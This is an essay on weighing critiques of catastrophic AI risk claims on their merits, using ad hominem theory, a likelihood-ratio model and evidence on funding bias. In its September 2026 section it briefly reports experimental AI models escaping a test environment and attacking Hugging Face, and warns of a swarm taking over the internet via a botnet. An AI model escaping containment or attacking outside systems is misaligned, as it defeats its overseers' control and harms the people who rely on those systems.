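# How to weigh outside critiques of AI risk arguments without dismissing them by motive

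## The dispute over catastrophic AI risk and the charges of motive on both sides

The catastrophic-risk claim is that advanced AI has a non-negligible chance of killing or permanently disempowering a large part of humanity. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the underlying problem in 1960, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a book about it, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. Since 2023 several well-known researchers have left AI companies and warned the public about the risk. Some uses of the word "catastrophic" are broader. In 2026 Semafor reported on an MIT survey of 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 categories of AI risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome before 2030. The survey counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

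An outside critique is an objection to the claim of catastrophic AI risk from someone who does not belong to the AI safety research community. These critics include chip makers, politicians, linguists and psychologists, and their objections vary widely. Much of the dispute is about the people in it. Critics say that those who warn about catastrophe are trying to attract investment or seeking rules that would shut out competitors. The people giving the warnings accuse the critics of protecting profits or a political programme. Nearly everyone prominent in the dispute has a motive, meaning a financial, political, ideological or social reason for wanting a conclusion to be accepted, whether or not they are aware of it.

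### The argument in outline

People reach the catastrophic-risk claim by different routes, but most versions rest on three premises:

1. Developers will build AI systems that surpass people at research, planning, hacking and persuasion, and that pursue goals over long periods with little supervision.
2. Nobody yet knows how to give such a system exactly the goals its makers intend, or how to verify afterwards which goals it has.
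3. Competition between companies and between countries pushes developers to go ahead before anyone has solved that problem.

If all three hold, someone may well deploy a system that works against human interests and that people can no longer stop. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell made a short version of this argument in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wrote that the danger lies in "deploying an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives", and that the machine need not be conscious or malevolent.

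Some support for the second and third premises comes from inside the industry. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment is the work of making a system's goals match the ones its makers intend, and superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) quoted the remark and described a competitive trap in which no developer believes it can stop alone, because stopping would give the lead to whichever rival worries least.

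None of this establishes how likely a catastrophe is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a set probability of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that loss of control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. So a critic can accept all three premises and still think the risk is small, because they expect developers or governments to react in time. Several critics also question the step from losing control of a system to human extinction.

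### The critics, and the motives others see in them

The loudest critics in 2026 came from industry and from the technology right, the investors and founders who favour light regulation and mostly back President Trump. They mainly argue that the danger doesn't justify the harm that acting on it would do. Jensen Huang heads Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI models run on. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reported that in July he warned policymakers against letting "science fiction" fears drive policy, because overreaction could slow adoption and weaken American competitiveness. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March, argued in August that a federal AI regulator would make developers wait for approval of their models and handicap the United States against China.

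Opponents see money as the motive here, and they have some evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg each phoned Trump in May to head off an executive order on AI. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that develop advanced models. Sacks, in turn, accuses Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture" by frightening the government into strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) reports Amodei's reply that many of the rules Anthropic has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, thresholds that anyone can look up. Kahn agrees with Amodei that rules are needed but concedes that large firms usually find compliance easier.

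Scholars of AI ethics, many of them on the political left, complain instead that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI already hurts. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their largest models for six months. Researchers who study discrimination and other present harms objected that the letter put speculative dangers ahead of damage the industry was already doing. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collects the charges that the two camps trade, including the reply that the ethics camp's complaint is really about status or politically one-sided "pet issues".

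A third group of critics, mostly academics, expects AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did, through institutions that have time to adapt. "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gave this view its name. People who doubt dramatic forecasts are often accused of doubting them for psychological reasons. Louis Rosenberg, who runs the company Unanimous AI, wrote that society had entered a stage of grief and that "AI denialists" were coping with the fear of losing their mental supremacy to machines. The lawyer Richard Stevens disputed that diagnosis in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, noting that Rosenberg named no denialists.

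The psychologist and public intellectual Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence is the ability to reach goals and does not bring a wish to dominate. Yann LeCun made the same point while he was a leading AI scientist at Meta. Fast Company Middle East quotes him as seeing "no correlation between being smart and wanting to take over". Those who warn of catastrophe reply that a system with a badly specified goal might seize control as a means to that goal, even if it had no desire for power itself. The two sides disagree on substance here, but the suspicions about motive depend on who is speaking. Although Pinker and LeCun make the same argument, an opponent can say that Pinker is protecting his thesis that human life keeps improving and that LeCun was protecting his employer's business.

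The last group thinks that safety organisations are too close to the companies they worry about. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) compares AI regulation with drone regulation, where aviation engineers did years of dull work on collisions and falling machines. Greenwood complains that AI's would-be overseers share houses, parties and reading lists with company staff, and treat fraud or lost jobs as trivial compared with the apocalypse. The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026). He argues that the industry itself imposed the extinction story, and that critics should contest the framing rather than the probabilities. Professional grievance is the easiest motive to allege here, since Greenwood also says that experienced policy experts outside the clique have lost their jobs.

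### Ways of going wrong about motive

Dismissal by motive means rejecting an argument because of its author's supposed motives, without showing a fault in the argument. Logicians and essayists have named several overlapping varieties, and both sides of the AI debate use them.

In a circumstantial ad hominem, someone infers from a speaker's job, shareholdings or allegiances that the speaker's claim is false or argument is bad. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, the conservative outlet The Daily Wire called him an entry-level employee and a political operative, noted that he might hold shares in OpenAI, and suggested a marketing stunt. In the same article, The Daily Wire also raised a proper objection, pointing out that Coxon never explained how AI gets from hacking one website to destroying humanity, and that most critical infrastructure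 in the United States has no physical connection to the internet. The objection's merit does not depend on who Coxon is or what The Daily Wire wants, and a security engineer could test the claim about infrastructure.

The genetic fallacy is inferring that a belief is false from where it came from. Some ethics scholars trace all concern about misaligned AI to eugenics, through a group of movements they call TESCREAL (short for transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four related currents). Bristow and colleagues report the natural reply that preventing an AI disaster is worthwhile whatever else the people who first worried about it believed. The history cannot settle whether anyone can control a superintelligent system, though it may still matter for the question of whose values shape the research.

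C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian apologist, coined "Bulverism" in the 1940s for the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he came to be so silly. He named it after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who learns the habit when he hears his mother answer a point of geometry with "you say that because you are a man". Some people worried about AI risk have argued this way too. After the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that AI would empower people and not exterminate them, a commenter in the forum thread *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us* (2014) responded, "It must be motivated cognition." The commenter could not believe that a smart person would reach such a conclusion without an enormous blind spot, and did not discuss whether the conclusion was mistaken.

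Poisoning the well means discrediting a speaker before the audience has heard the argument. Mind Matters applies the term to Rosenberg's "denialism", since nobody wants to side with a denialist. The label "doomer" discredits people on the other side in the same way. Gizmodo reported that Coxon called the word "kind of insane", in an article whose headline called him a "doomlord". The phrase "enormous weirdos" in Greenwood's title also poisons the well, which is a pity, because readers could investigate the complaint about social ties between overseers and companies.

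### Etzioni against Dafoe and Russell, 2016

Two years after that forum thread, Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* with a headline stating that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He had asked 193 fellows of the main American association for AI research one question: when will superintelligence arrive? AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that of the 80 who answered, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni treated anything past 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon. He also quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

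Dafoe and Russell replied to Etzioni in the same magazine. They pointed out that he had drawn a conclusion about danger from a poll about timing. Bostrom had surveyed the hundred most cited AI researchers about danger, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll and was surprised to be counted among the unworried. They also accused Etzioni of presenting an ad hominem attack on Bostrom as a dispute about survey data.

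Etzioni opened his response, printed below Dafoe and Russell's on 2 November, by apologizing for the Trump comparison, and he agreed that everyone should refrain from ad hominem attacks. He stood by his survey and said that plenty of disagreement remained. The apology did not weaken his case, because the insult had never supported it. Dafoe and Russell's strongest objection was to the wording of his survey question, which readers could check for themselves.

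### September 2026

The next round was far larger, with more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signing a letter that asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. They signed it after experimental OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment in July 2026, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that stores code.

On Tuesday 8 September Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent about three years, most of them at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His fuller argument was more measured. According to The Next Web's summary, he considered the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure around it, though not fake, and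 said that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Hubinger backed him the next day and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. This was a personal estimate, and many serious researchers would put the chance far lower.

Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024, which made a very similar complaint, drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes part of the difference to public anger over data centres, and part to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible just because people encounter it everywhere. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against the warning.

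The charges of motive came almost at once. Musk called the episode a "psy op". The researcher Parker Thayer noted that safety campaigners had spread the post in its first minutes, and that some of their funders were also Anthropic investors. In *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, Ough (2026) reports that the investors say they put money in to steer the company towards caution. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, and that he still held equity in OpenAI.

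On Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down. He argued that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that within six to twelve months a more capable version of the Hugging Face swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, then coordination among democracies, then a global agreement. Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the idea, and so did Musk, days after his "psy op" remark.

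Trump replied on Monday with six posts. He called the fear that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'", according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). He also asked why AI firms would want regulation that would bankrupt them. Sacks, his ally, had been saying that Anthropic wanted regulation because it would profit. Their disagreement about whether the same proposal would help or ruin AI firms suggests that their accounts of its motive depended little on the proposal itself. Attacks on safety advocates multiplied over the following weeks, and Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, made a similar accusation in return by linking many of the attacks to the industry.

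The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the extinction forecast is wrong, and he was already saying so in The Star's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023). Yet Marcus (2026) begins *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* by defending Coxon. He wrote that people were spreading lies about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and calling him a Democratic operative without real evidence. He also thought it was absurd to call someone with more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI "entry-level".

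Marcus then distinguished between Coxon's claims. Coxon was well placed to report what people at the two companies think, and Hubinger had corroborated him, but how a machine would exterminate a species was outside Coxon's expertise. Marcus argued that even if a superintelligent system had hostile aims, someone would still have to show how it would kill every human, and he had never seen that done with any sophistication. This objection again concerns the gap between losing control and extinction, and it is better than anything in the attacks on Coxon's character. It applies less to the broader claim of catastrophic risk, which also covers disasters that leave survivors.

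A harsh critic of the people he calls "Doomers" argues that a decade of their warnings has mostly made the AI companies richer, because each new alarm brings in more investment. This is a claim about the effect of the warnings. It could be true even if the people giving them were entirely sincere, and investment records would help to test it.

### When the author has a stake

When Amodei asked in his essay for the commercial AI race to slow, his company was leading it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that the concern is genuine and agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei's stake matters a good deal to that objection, because anyone who accepts self-regulation has to trust the companies. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the report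 that a swarm of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, because outsiders can investigate it.

A legislator who refused to hear anyone with an interest in the outcome would exclude Amodei, Sacks, Huang, and Coxon, who owns OpenAI shares, along with most people who have inside knowledge of the strongest systems. But believing them all without checking would mean relying on a product's sellers to describe its dangers. When an author gains if others accept an argument, readers need to work out how much of it they can check without trusting the author, and how far to discount the rest.

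## What a critic's motive can and cannot show

Critics of the claim that AI poses a catastrophic risk usually offer both arguments, which a reader can check step by step, and testimony, which rests on the critic's word. A critic's motive is a reason to trust the testimony less, but it doesn't affect whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises.

A critic's motive matters most when a claim rests on the critic's word. Suppose an executive at a chip company says that no AI system can hack a power station that has no network connection, and that his own engineers have tested the newest models and seen nothing alarming. A listener then learns that he owns a lot of the company's stock. This doesn't affect the claim about power stations, which a grid engineer can still check. But the listener now has less reason to believe the claim about the tests, having only the executive's word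 for it. Similarly, the statistician R. A. Fisher advised tobacco manufacturers, but he was still right that a correlation alone does not prove a cause.

Whether a step in an argument works as argument or as testimony depends on whether the reader can check it. A legislator who can follow nine steps of a twelve-step argument about machine learning is taking the other three on trust, so for her those three are testimony. Worsnip, in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, points out that self-serving arguments are often hard to fault on their merits alone. Judging only the argument therefore doesn't solve the legislator's problem, but she can reduce it by finding someone who can check the three steps and doesn't share the author's motive.

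### When a charge of bias is fair

Logic textbooks commonly treat any appeal to an opponent's interests as a fallacy. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, thinks the textbooks are wrong, because people who bring up an opponent's interests are rarely claiming to have refuted anything. He gives the example of a 2005 talk in which Howard Barker, a cloud physicist at the Canadian weather service, showed a slide saying that people with much to lose from a change of policy were behind almost all criticism of climate predictions. When Hitchcock later suggested that the remark was a warning to scrutinise the critics' arguments, Barker agreed that he had meant it that way. Hitchcock considers the warning legitimate but thinks it would be a mistake to offer it as proof that the critics were wrong.

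When someone at the talk asked what the audience should conclude, Barker first answered that the critics "are not motivated by a scientific interest in the truth". A listener could easily take that as a reason to ignore the critics' arguments.

Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who wrote widely on fallacies, tried to define the limits on citing a critic's motive. *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (Krabbe and Walton, 1993) discusses an argument about acid rain between Bob and Wilma. Wilma says that reports exaggerate the problem and that action would cost too much. Bob points out that she sits on the board of an American coal company. Krabbe and Walton consider his remark a valuable contribution if Wilma had not disclosed this to the others. The remark puts the burden on her to respond, and listeners may presume against her argument until she does.

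But Wilma has to be able to answer. She might concede that people expect a coal director to talk this way, and then cite an independent agency that investigated and reached the same conclusion. Bob makes a mistake if he treats her directorship as settling the question. He makes a worse one if he says that nobody on a coal board could ever assess acid rain objectively, because then no reply from Wilma could count for anything.

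Krabbe and Walton also point out that Wilma is open to attack whichever side she takes. If she had said that acid rain was a serious problem, her critics could have called her a hypocrite for working for a company that causes it. Krabbe and Walton call this the Houtlosser Dilemma, and heads of AI companies face it too. If Dario Amodei plays down the dangers of AI, critics can say he is protecting his sales, and if he stresses them, critics can call him a hypocrite for building AI or say he is scheming to get regulation. When critics can make a charge whatever a person says, the fact that they can make it is no evidence of whether the person is right.

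Whether it is fair to raise a critic's motive also depends on the setting. In *Case Study of the Use of a Circumstantial Ad Hominem* (2000), Walton writes that the proper target of a personal attack is the arguer's credibility, and that some attacks are reasonable, others weak and others fallacious. A barrister may fairly raise a witness's financial interest, because the jury has to decide whether to believe the witness. The same remark is out of place in a seminar where everybody can see the data. The setting also affects whether a one-sided argument is misleading. A lobbyist who argues for a client at a public hearing deceives nobody, but a supposedly neutral report to a government would mislead its readers if it argued the same way.

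### Beliefs with suspect origins

Philosophers debate a related question about what a person should do on learning that something irrelevant has shaped a belief. The standard example comes from G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later realised that philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between statements true by their meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is, while those trained at Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

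Some causes of belief are harmless. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, imagines believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. Cohen's case is different. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, defines the troublesome kind of influence as one that affects a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. A critic's shareholding is usually of this kind, because it may influence what he thinks about extinction but doesn't make extinction any less likely.

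According to Vavova, White holds that such discoveries worry us only because they come with something else, mainly disagreement. On this view, Cohen's real problem is that equally able people at Harvard looked at the same arguments and reached the opposite conclusion. Vavova replies that there can be reason to worry even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed an entire population, everyone would agree, but anyone who found out about the brainwashing would still have reason to doubt what they had been taught.

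Her own account starts from an imaginary experiment. You read data on pet therapy for ill elderly people and find the evidence that it works overwhelming. The experimenters then tell you that they showed half the participants subliminal images that made them read the data in a particular way, and that they can't say which half you were in. You can't reply that pet therapy obviously works and that you were lucky to escape the priming, because your confidence in the therapy is what is in question. The experimenter has no such reason for doubt. She could have been primed too, but nothing suggests that she was.

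Vavova concludes from this that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. An independent reason can't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. The size of the revision depends on how likely the bad influence is and how much damage it does.

The principle also applies when a reader judges someone else. A critic's motive matters to the extent that it gives the reader reason to think the critic is unreliable on this question, and that reason must be independent of the critic's conclusion. Bulverism fails this test because it assumes the critic is wrong.

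The principle also rules out many accusations, because almost anyone can be given a motive. *Caution On Bias Arguments* (Slate Star Codex, 2019) observes that a liberal could discount everything its author writes because he is a well-off straight white man, and that a conservative could do the same because he is an atheist Jewish psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. Naming a bias shows only that error is possible, which was already true. The accuser has to show that the bias probably affected the argument, and strongly enough to matter.

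Some philosophers go further and deny that a belief's origins matter at all. Ronald Dworkin thought that a person with good reasons for a belief could count it as luck that his upbringing led him to them. Vavova answers that someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe Portland is the capital of Maine should obviously become less sure of it. Worsnip agrees with her and applies the point to politics. He describes Connor, a billionaire who has sincerely concluded, from fairly sophisticated arguments, that income tax is theft. The belief suits Connor's interests so well that they have quite probably steered his thinking, even though it doesn't feel that way to him. Worsnip concludes that pointing this out is not a fallacy.

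Worsnip also objects to how philosophers argue that a belief's origins are irrelevant, and the objection seems right. They tend to stipulate, in each example, that the evidence supports the person's belief, which makes the suspect origin look like a distraction. In real life nobody supplies that stipulation. When a minister listens to a chip maker on AI risk, neither of them knows in advance whether the evidence supports the chip maker's view.

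A reader doesn't have to give up a view on discovering that a rich man shares it. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses "gray cases", in which a belief's suspect origin causes real worry but doesn't justify abandoning the belief. Yarandi argues that discovering such an origin is a practical reason to inquire further. Many charges of motive in the AI dispute are probably gray cases.

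### How large the discount should be

A simple model based on the likelihood ratio shows how much weight testimony loses. The ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. At a ratio of 1, the evidence should leave the odds on the claim unchanged, and at a ratio of 4, it should quadruple them.

Let X be the claim that a proposed safety test would delay new AI models by at least six months, and suppose that an industry critic asserts X. With probability *b*, the critic's motive settles the matter and she would assert X whatever the facts. Otherwise she reports what she has found, and she is right with probability *r*. The chance of hearing her assert X is therefore:

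- b + (1 − b)r if X is true
- b + (1 − b)(1 − r) if X is false

Dividing the upper line by the lower gives the likelihood ratio:

(b + (1 − b)r) / (b + (1 − b)(1 − r))

The table shows the results for a critic who is right 80% of the time when her motive doesn't interfere. The last column gives the probability that a listener who started at 50% should put on X after hearing her.

| b | Chance she asserts X if true | Chance she asserts X if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of X afterwards |
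|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 2.1 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.07 | 52% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The likelihood ratio falls steeply at first, and a critic whose motive decides her answer only a quarter of the time has lost nearly half of hers. At *b* = 0.9, a listener learns almost nothing from her. She need not be lying, since *b* covers the sincere Connor as well as a paid liar.

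But the ratio never drops below 1 as long as *r* is at least 0.5. The chance of hearing the assertion when X is true minus the chance when X is false is (1 − b)(2r − 1), and neither factor is negative under that condition. So a motive can make a critic's testimony worthless, but it can't turn the testimony into evidence for the opposite. The essay *The Genetic Fallacy* uses the slogan "reversed stupidity is not intelligence" for this point. A listener who becomes more worried about AI because a chip maker says not to worry has made a mistake, at least on these assumptions.

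A critic's assertion of X counts as evidence against X only if it is less reliable than a coin toss. With *r* = 0.3 and no bias, for example, the ratio is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. This bears on what some philosophers call "unwelcome epistemic company". *You can always discredit one true story by setting up ten others* describes it as the problem of finding that someone who forms beliefs unreliably, or who has abhorrent values, agrees with you. In the model, an unreliable ally gives you reason to change your mind only if they are wrong more often than right.

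Suppose the same critic says that the test would *not* cause a six-month delay. Her motive would never lead her to say this, so she must be reporting honestly. The chance of hearing it is (1 − b)r if there would be no such delay and (1 − b)(1 − r) if there would be. In the ratio of these chances, (1 − b) cancels, leaving r/(1 − r), which is 4 when *r* is 0.8. A statement against interest is therefore as strong evidence as the same statement from an unbiased speaker, unless *b* = 1, in which case she would never make it. A listener who began at 50% should now put the chance of the delay at 20%.

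Such statements are rare when the bias is strong. At *b* = 0.9, the critic makes one only 8% of the time when it would be true and 2% of the time when it would be false, so a listener who had dismissed her as a lobbyist would miss the most useful thing she is likely to say.

### Where the model breaks down

Of the formula's several assumptions, the most likely to fail is that the motive is equally likely to dictate the answer whether X is true or false. Suppose X is "our product is safe", and a company's public relations office dictates the spokesman's answer 90% of the time when the product is dangerous but only 20% of the time when it is safe. If he is otherwise honest and right 80% of the time, he says "safe" with probability 0.92 when the product is dangerous and 0.84 when it is safe. The likelihood ratio is 0.91, so his reassurance is weak evidence of danger. This exception to the rule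 about opposites is narrow because it requires a large gap between the two rates. The accuser also needs some evidence that the company reassures people more when it has something to hide.

Testimony can also be stronger evidence than the table shows when fear of exposure lowers *b* specifically for false statements. Directors of a public company can be sued for a false statement to investors, and a scientist who misreports data that others hold will probably be caught. A motivated critic therefore deserves more trust on a matter of record than on a forecast for 2040, because nobody can hold a wrong forecast against him for years.

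Statements against interest need care because the listener has to know where the speaker's interest lies. When the head of an AI company says that his product may be dangerous, he might lose customers, but he might also impress investors or bring in rules that hurt smaller rivals. Even Amodei's opponents disagree about whether he stands to gain. If nobody can tell whether a statement goes against the speaker's interest, it shouldn't get the full weight of 4. A harmless admission may also be meant to win trust for the speaker's next claim. An admission deserves the most weight when it is specific and clearly against the speaker's interest.

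In the model, the critic always speaks, but real critics can stay silent. If someone who would have been eager to announce good news says nothing, that silence is evidence that the news was bad. The model also covers only one critic. Two independent critics with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of 2.25, but ten employees repeating the same company briefing provide no more evidence than the briefing alone.

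Finally, the listener has to estimate *b*, and the formula doesn't rule out the tempting choice of 0.9 for opponents and 0 for friends. A critic's record gives some guidance. If the critic has several times said things that hurt his own side, *b* can't be close to 1.

### Sound reasoning from selected evidence

In the hardest case, which falls between argument and testimony, a motivated author makes no false statements and reasons well but presents evidence selectively. Readers who check the argument find nothing wrong, because the fault is in what the author left out.

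If a deductive argument is valid and its premises are true, no missing fact can make its conclusion false. Most arguments about AI risk instead go from examples, trends or test results to a likely conclusion, which more evidence can overturn. A critic might list ten technologies whose early opponents predicted disaster, note that no disaster came, and conclude that the AI warnings are probably wrong too. Even if all ten stories are accurate, the list gives little support to that conclusion unless we also know how many warnings turned out to be right, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol. Suber, in *The One-Sidedness Fallacy*, describes the general fault as giving reasons for a thesis without considering the reasons against it, and remarks that it is easy to find something to say for virtually any thesis.

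Selective publication can make even a flawless study weak evidence. Suppose a study of some AI hazard gives a reassuring result with probability 0.8 if the hazard is small and 0.2 if it is large. A single reassuring study then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of a small hazard. If a company runs three such independent studies and publishes only a reassuring one, the ratio falls to about 2, because at least one of the three will be reassuring 99% of the time if the hazard is small and 49% of the time if it is large. With ten studies, the chance of having a reassuring one to publish is 89% even if the hazard is large, and the ratio falls to 1.12. To judge the published study, a reader needs to know how many others were run. If the nine unpublished ones were all alarming, the full set is strong evidence of a large hazard.

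Medical researchers have had to think about this for longer than most. In a report on work by Lisa Bero of the University of Sydney and her co-authors, Medical Xpress (2017) lists the points at which a sponsor can influence a study: the framing of the question, the design, the conduct, the analysis, the selective reporting of favourable results and the "spin" put on the conclusions. With small changes the list works for a critique of AI risk, or for a warning about it:

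- Compare the question the author asked with the conclusion. Etzioni's poll about timing, for example, could not support a conclusion about danger.
- Look at how the author chose the cases, models or years. Ask whether a start date two years earlier, or a different AI system, would have changed the result.
- Find out how many tests the author ran and whether there was a public plan before the results came in.
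- Read the results before the conclusions, and see whether the conclusions go further.
- Search for the best evidence on the other side and see whether the author mentions it. Someone with the opposite motive has often collected it already.

An author's motive is useful here, unlike with a deductive proof, because it suggests which evidence is likely to be missing. If a company that sells AI agents writes about their safety, a reader can start by looking for accident reports.

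### What funding does to published conclusions

The effect of funding has been easiest to measure in medicine, where many studies address similar questions but have different funders. In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) examined whether the conclusion of a review article, which summarises other people's research, was related to its quality, its authors' affiliations or some other feature. According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, they searched two medical databases and a database of symposium proceedings and found 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Very few were systematic, and three quarters did not disclose their funding.

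The BMJ item reported that reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties were "88 times more likely" to conclude that passive smoking is not harmful. That figure is an odds ratio, so it doesn't mean the conclusion was 88 times as common among those reviews. If 10% of the unaffiliated reviews found passive smoking harmless, an odds ratio of 88 would mean that about 91% of the affiliated ones did. That is still a very large difference, with the affiliated share about nine times the unaffiliated one.

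The effect in research on drugs and medical devices is much smaller. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with others. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The data on harms came from only four papers and were inconclusive (0.64 to 2.93).

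Lundh and colleagues also looked for the cause and mostly failed to find it. The sponsored studies were no worse on the usual measures of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and they were better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment). However, their conclusions matched their results less often (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). A reader using a standard checklist would have missed most of the bias, which suggests that it enters through choices the checklist doesn't cover. Some of the gap may be innocent, since a company has good reason to pay for large trials of drugs it already expects to work.

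These figures allow a rough guess at *b*. If half of independent studies are favourable, the model implies that a rise to 64% corresponds to a *b* of about 0.27, and a sponsored study has a likelihood ratio of about 2 where an independent one has 4. The tobacco reviews, on the 10% assumption, correspond to a *b* of about 0.9 and a ratio of barely more than 1. It was therefore sensible to use sponsored drug trials with caution, while the conclusions of the tobacco reviews were close to worthless as testimony. Both estimates of *b* depend on the assumptions, but the gap between them is more robust, and it is a good reason not to apply one standard discount to everyone with a financial interest.

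Most of the tobacco reviews were unsystematic, so their authors were free to pick their evidence. Systematic reviews follow set rules for finding and including studies, which may restrain an author with a conflict of interest. Hansen, Lundh and colleagues (2019), in *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews*, found it uncertain whether financial conflicts were associated with the results of such reviews. They still advise readers to prefer reviews by authors without conflicts and, if no such reviews exist, to treat the conclusions sceptically.

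The figures 1.27 and 88 don't carry over to AI. A drug trial has a defined product and an outcome that researchers can count within a few years, whereas no one can count catastrophes that have not happened. The medical studies also had an independent group for comparison. In AI, many of the experts have worked for the leading companies or hope to, and outsiders often have less access to the strongest models. A drug maker gains from favorable results, but AI companies may gain by making their products look either safe or formidable, and some of the philanthropists who pay for warnings about AI also own shares in Anthropic.

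The general pattern probably does carry over, in that conclusions tend to favour the funder and ordinary quality checks don't catch it. Researchers could measure this more directly for narrow questions. They could collect every published test of, say, whether a given model helps an amateur make a pathogen, sort the tests by who paid for them, and compare each test's conclusions with its results.

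### What an accusation does to readers

Readers do not seem to discount in proportion. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, one with 439 college students and one with 199 adults. (This is Ralph Barnes, a psychologist, not the Barnes of the tobacco study.) Participants read a series of scientific claims and rated their attitude to each. Each claim came with an attack on its empirical basis, on the scientist who made it, or on both.

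The attacks on the scientists may have done as much damage as the attacks on the evidence, and alleging a conflict of interest may have been as harmful as alleging fraud. The effects were moderate to fairly large, about 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations.

Some loss of trust was reasonable, because the participants could not inspect the data and had only testimony to go on. But a conflict of interest should reduce trust in a scientist less than fraud does. A fraudster's results are worthless, while the drug studies suggest that sponsored results can keep a good part of their value. The experiments also give some reason to question Hitchcock's doubt that anyone would be deceived by a leap from a person's bad character to the falsity of what they say. At least some readers appear to move a good part of the way toward that conclusion. Barnes and his co-authors have said they would like other researchers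 to demonstrate the effect with different materials and methods.

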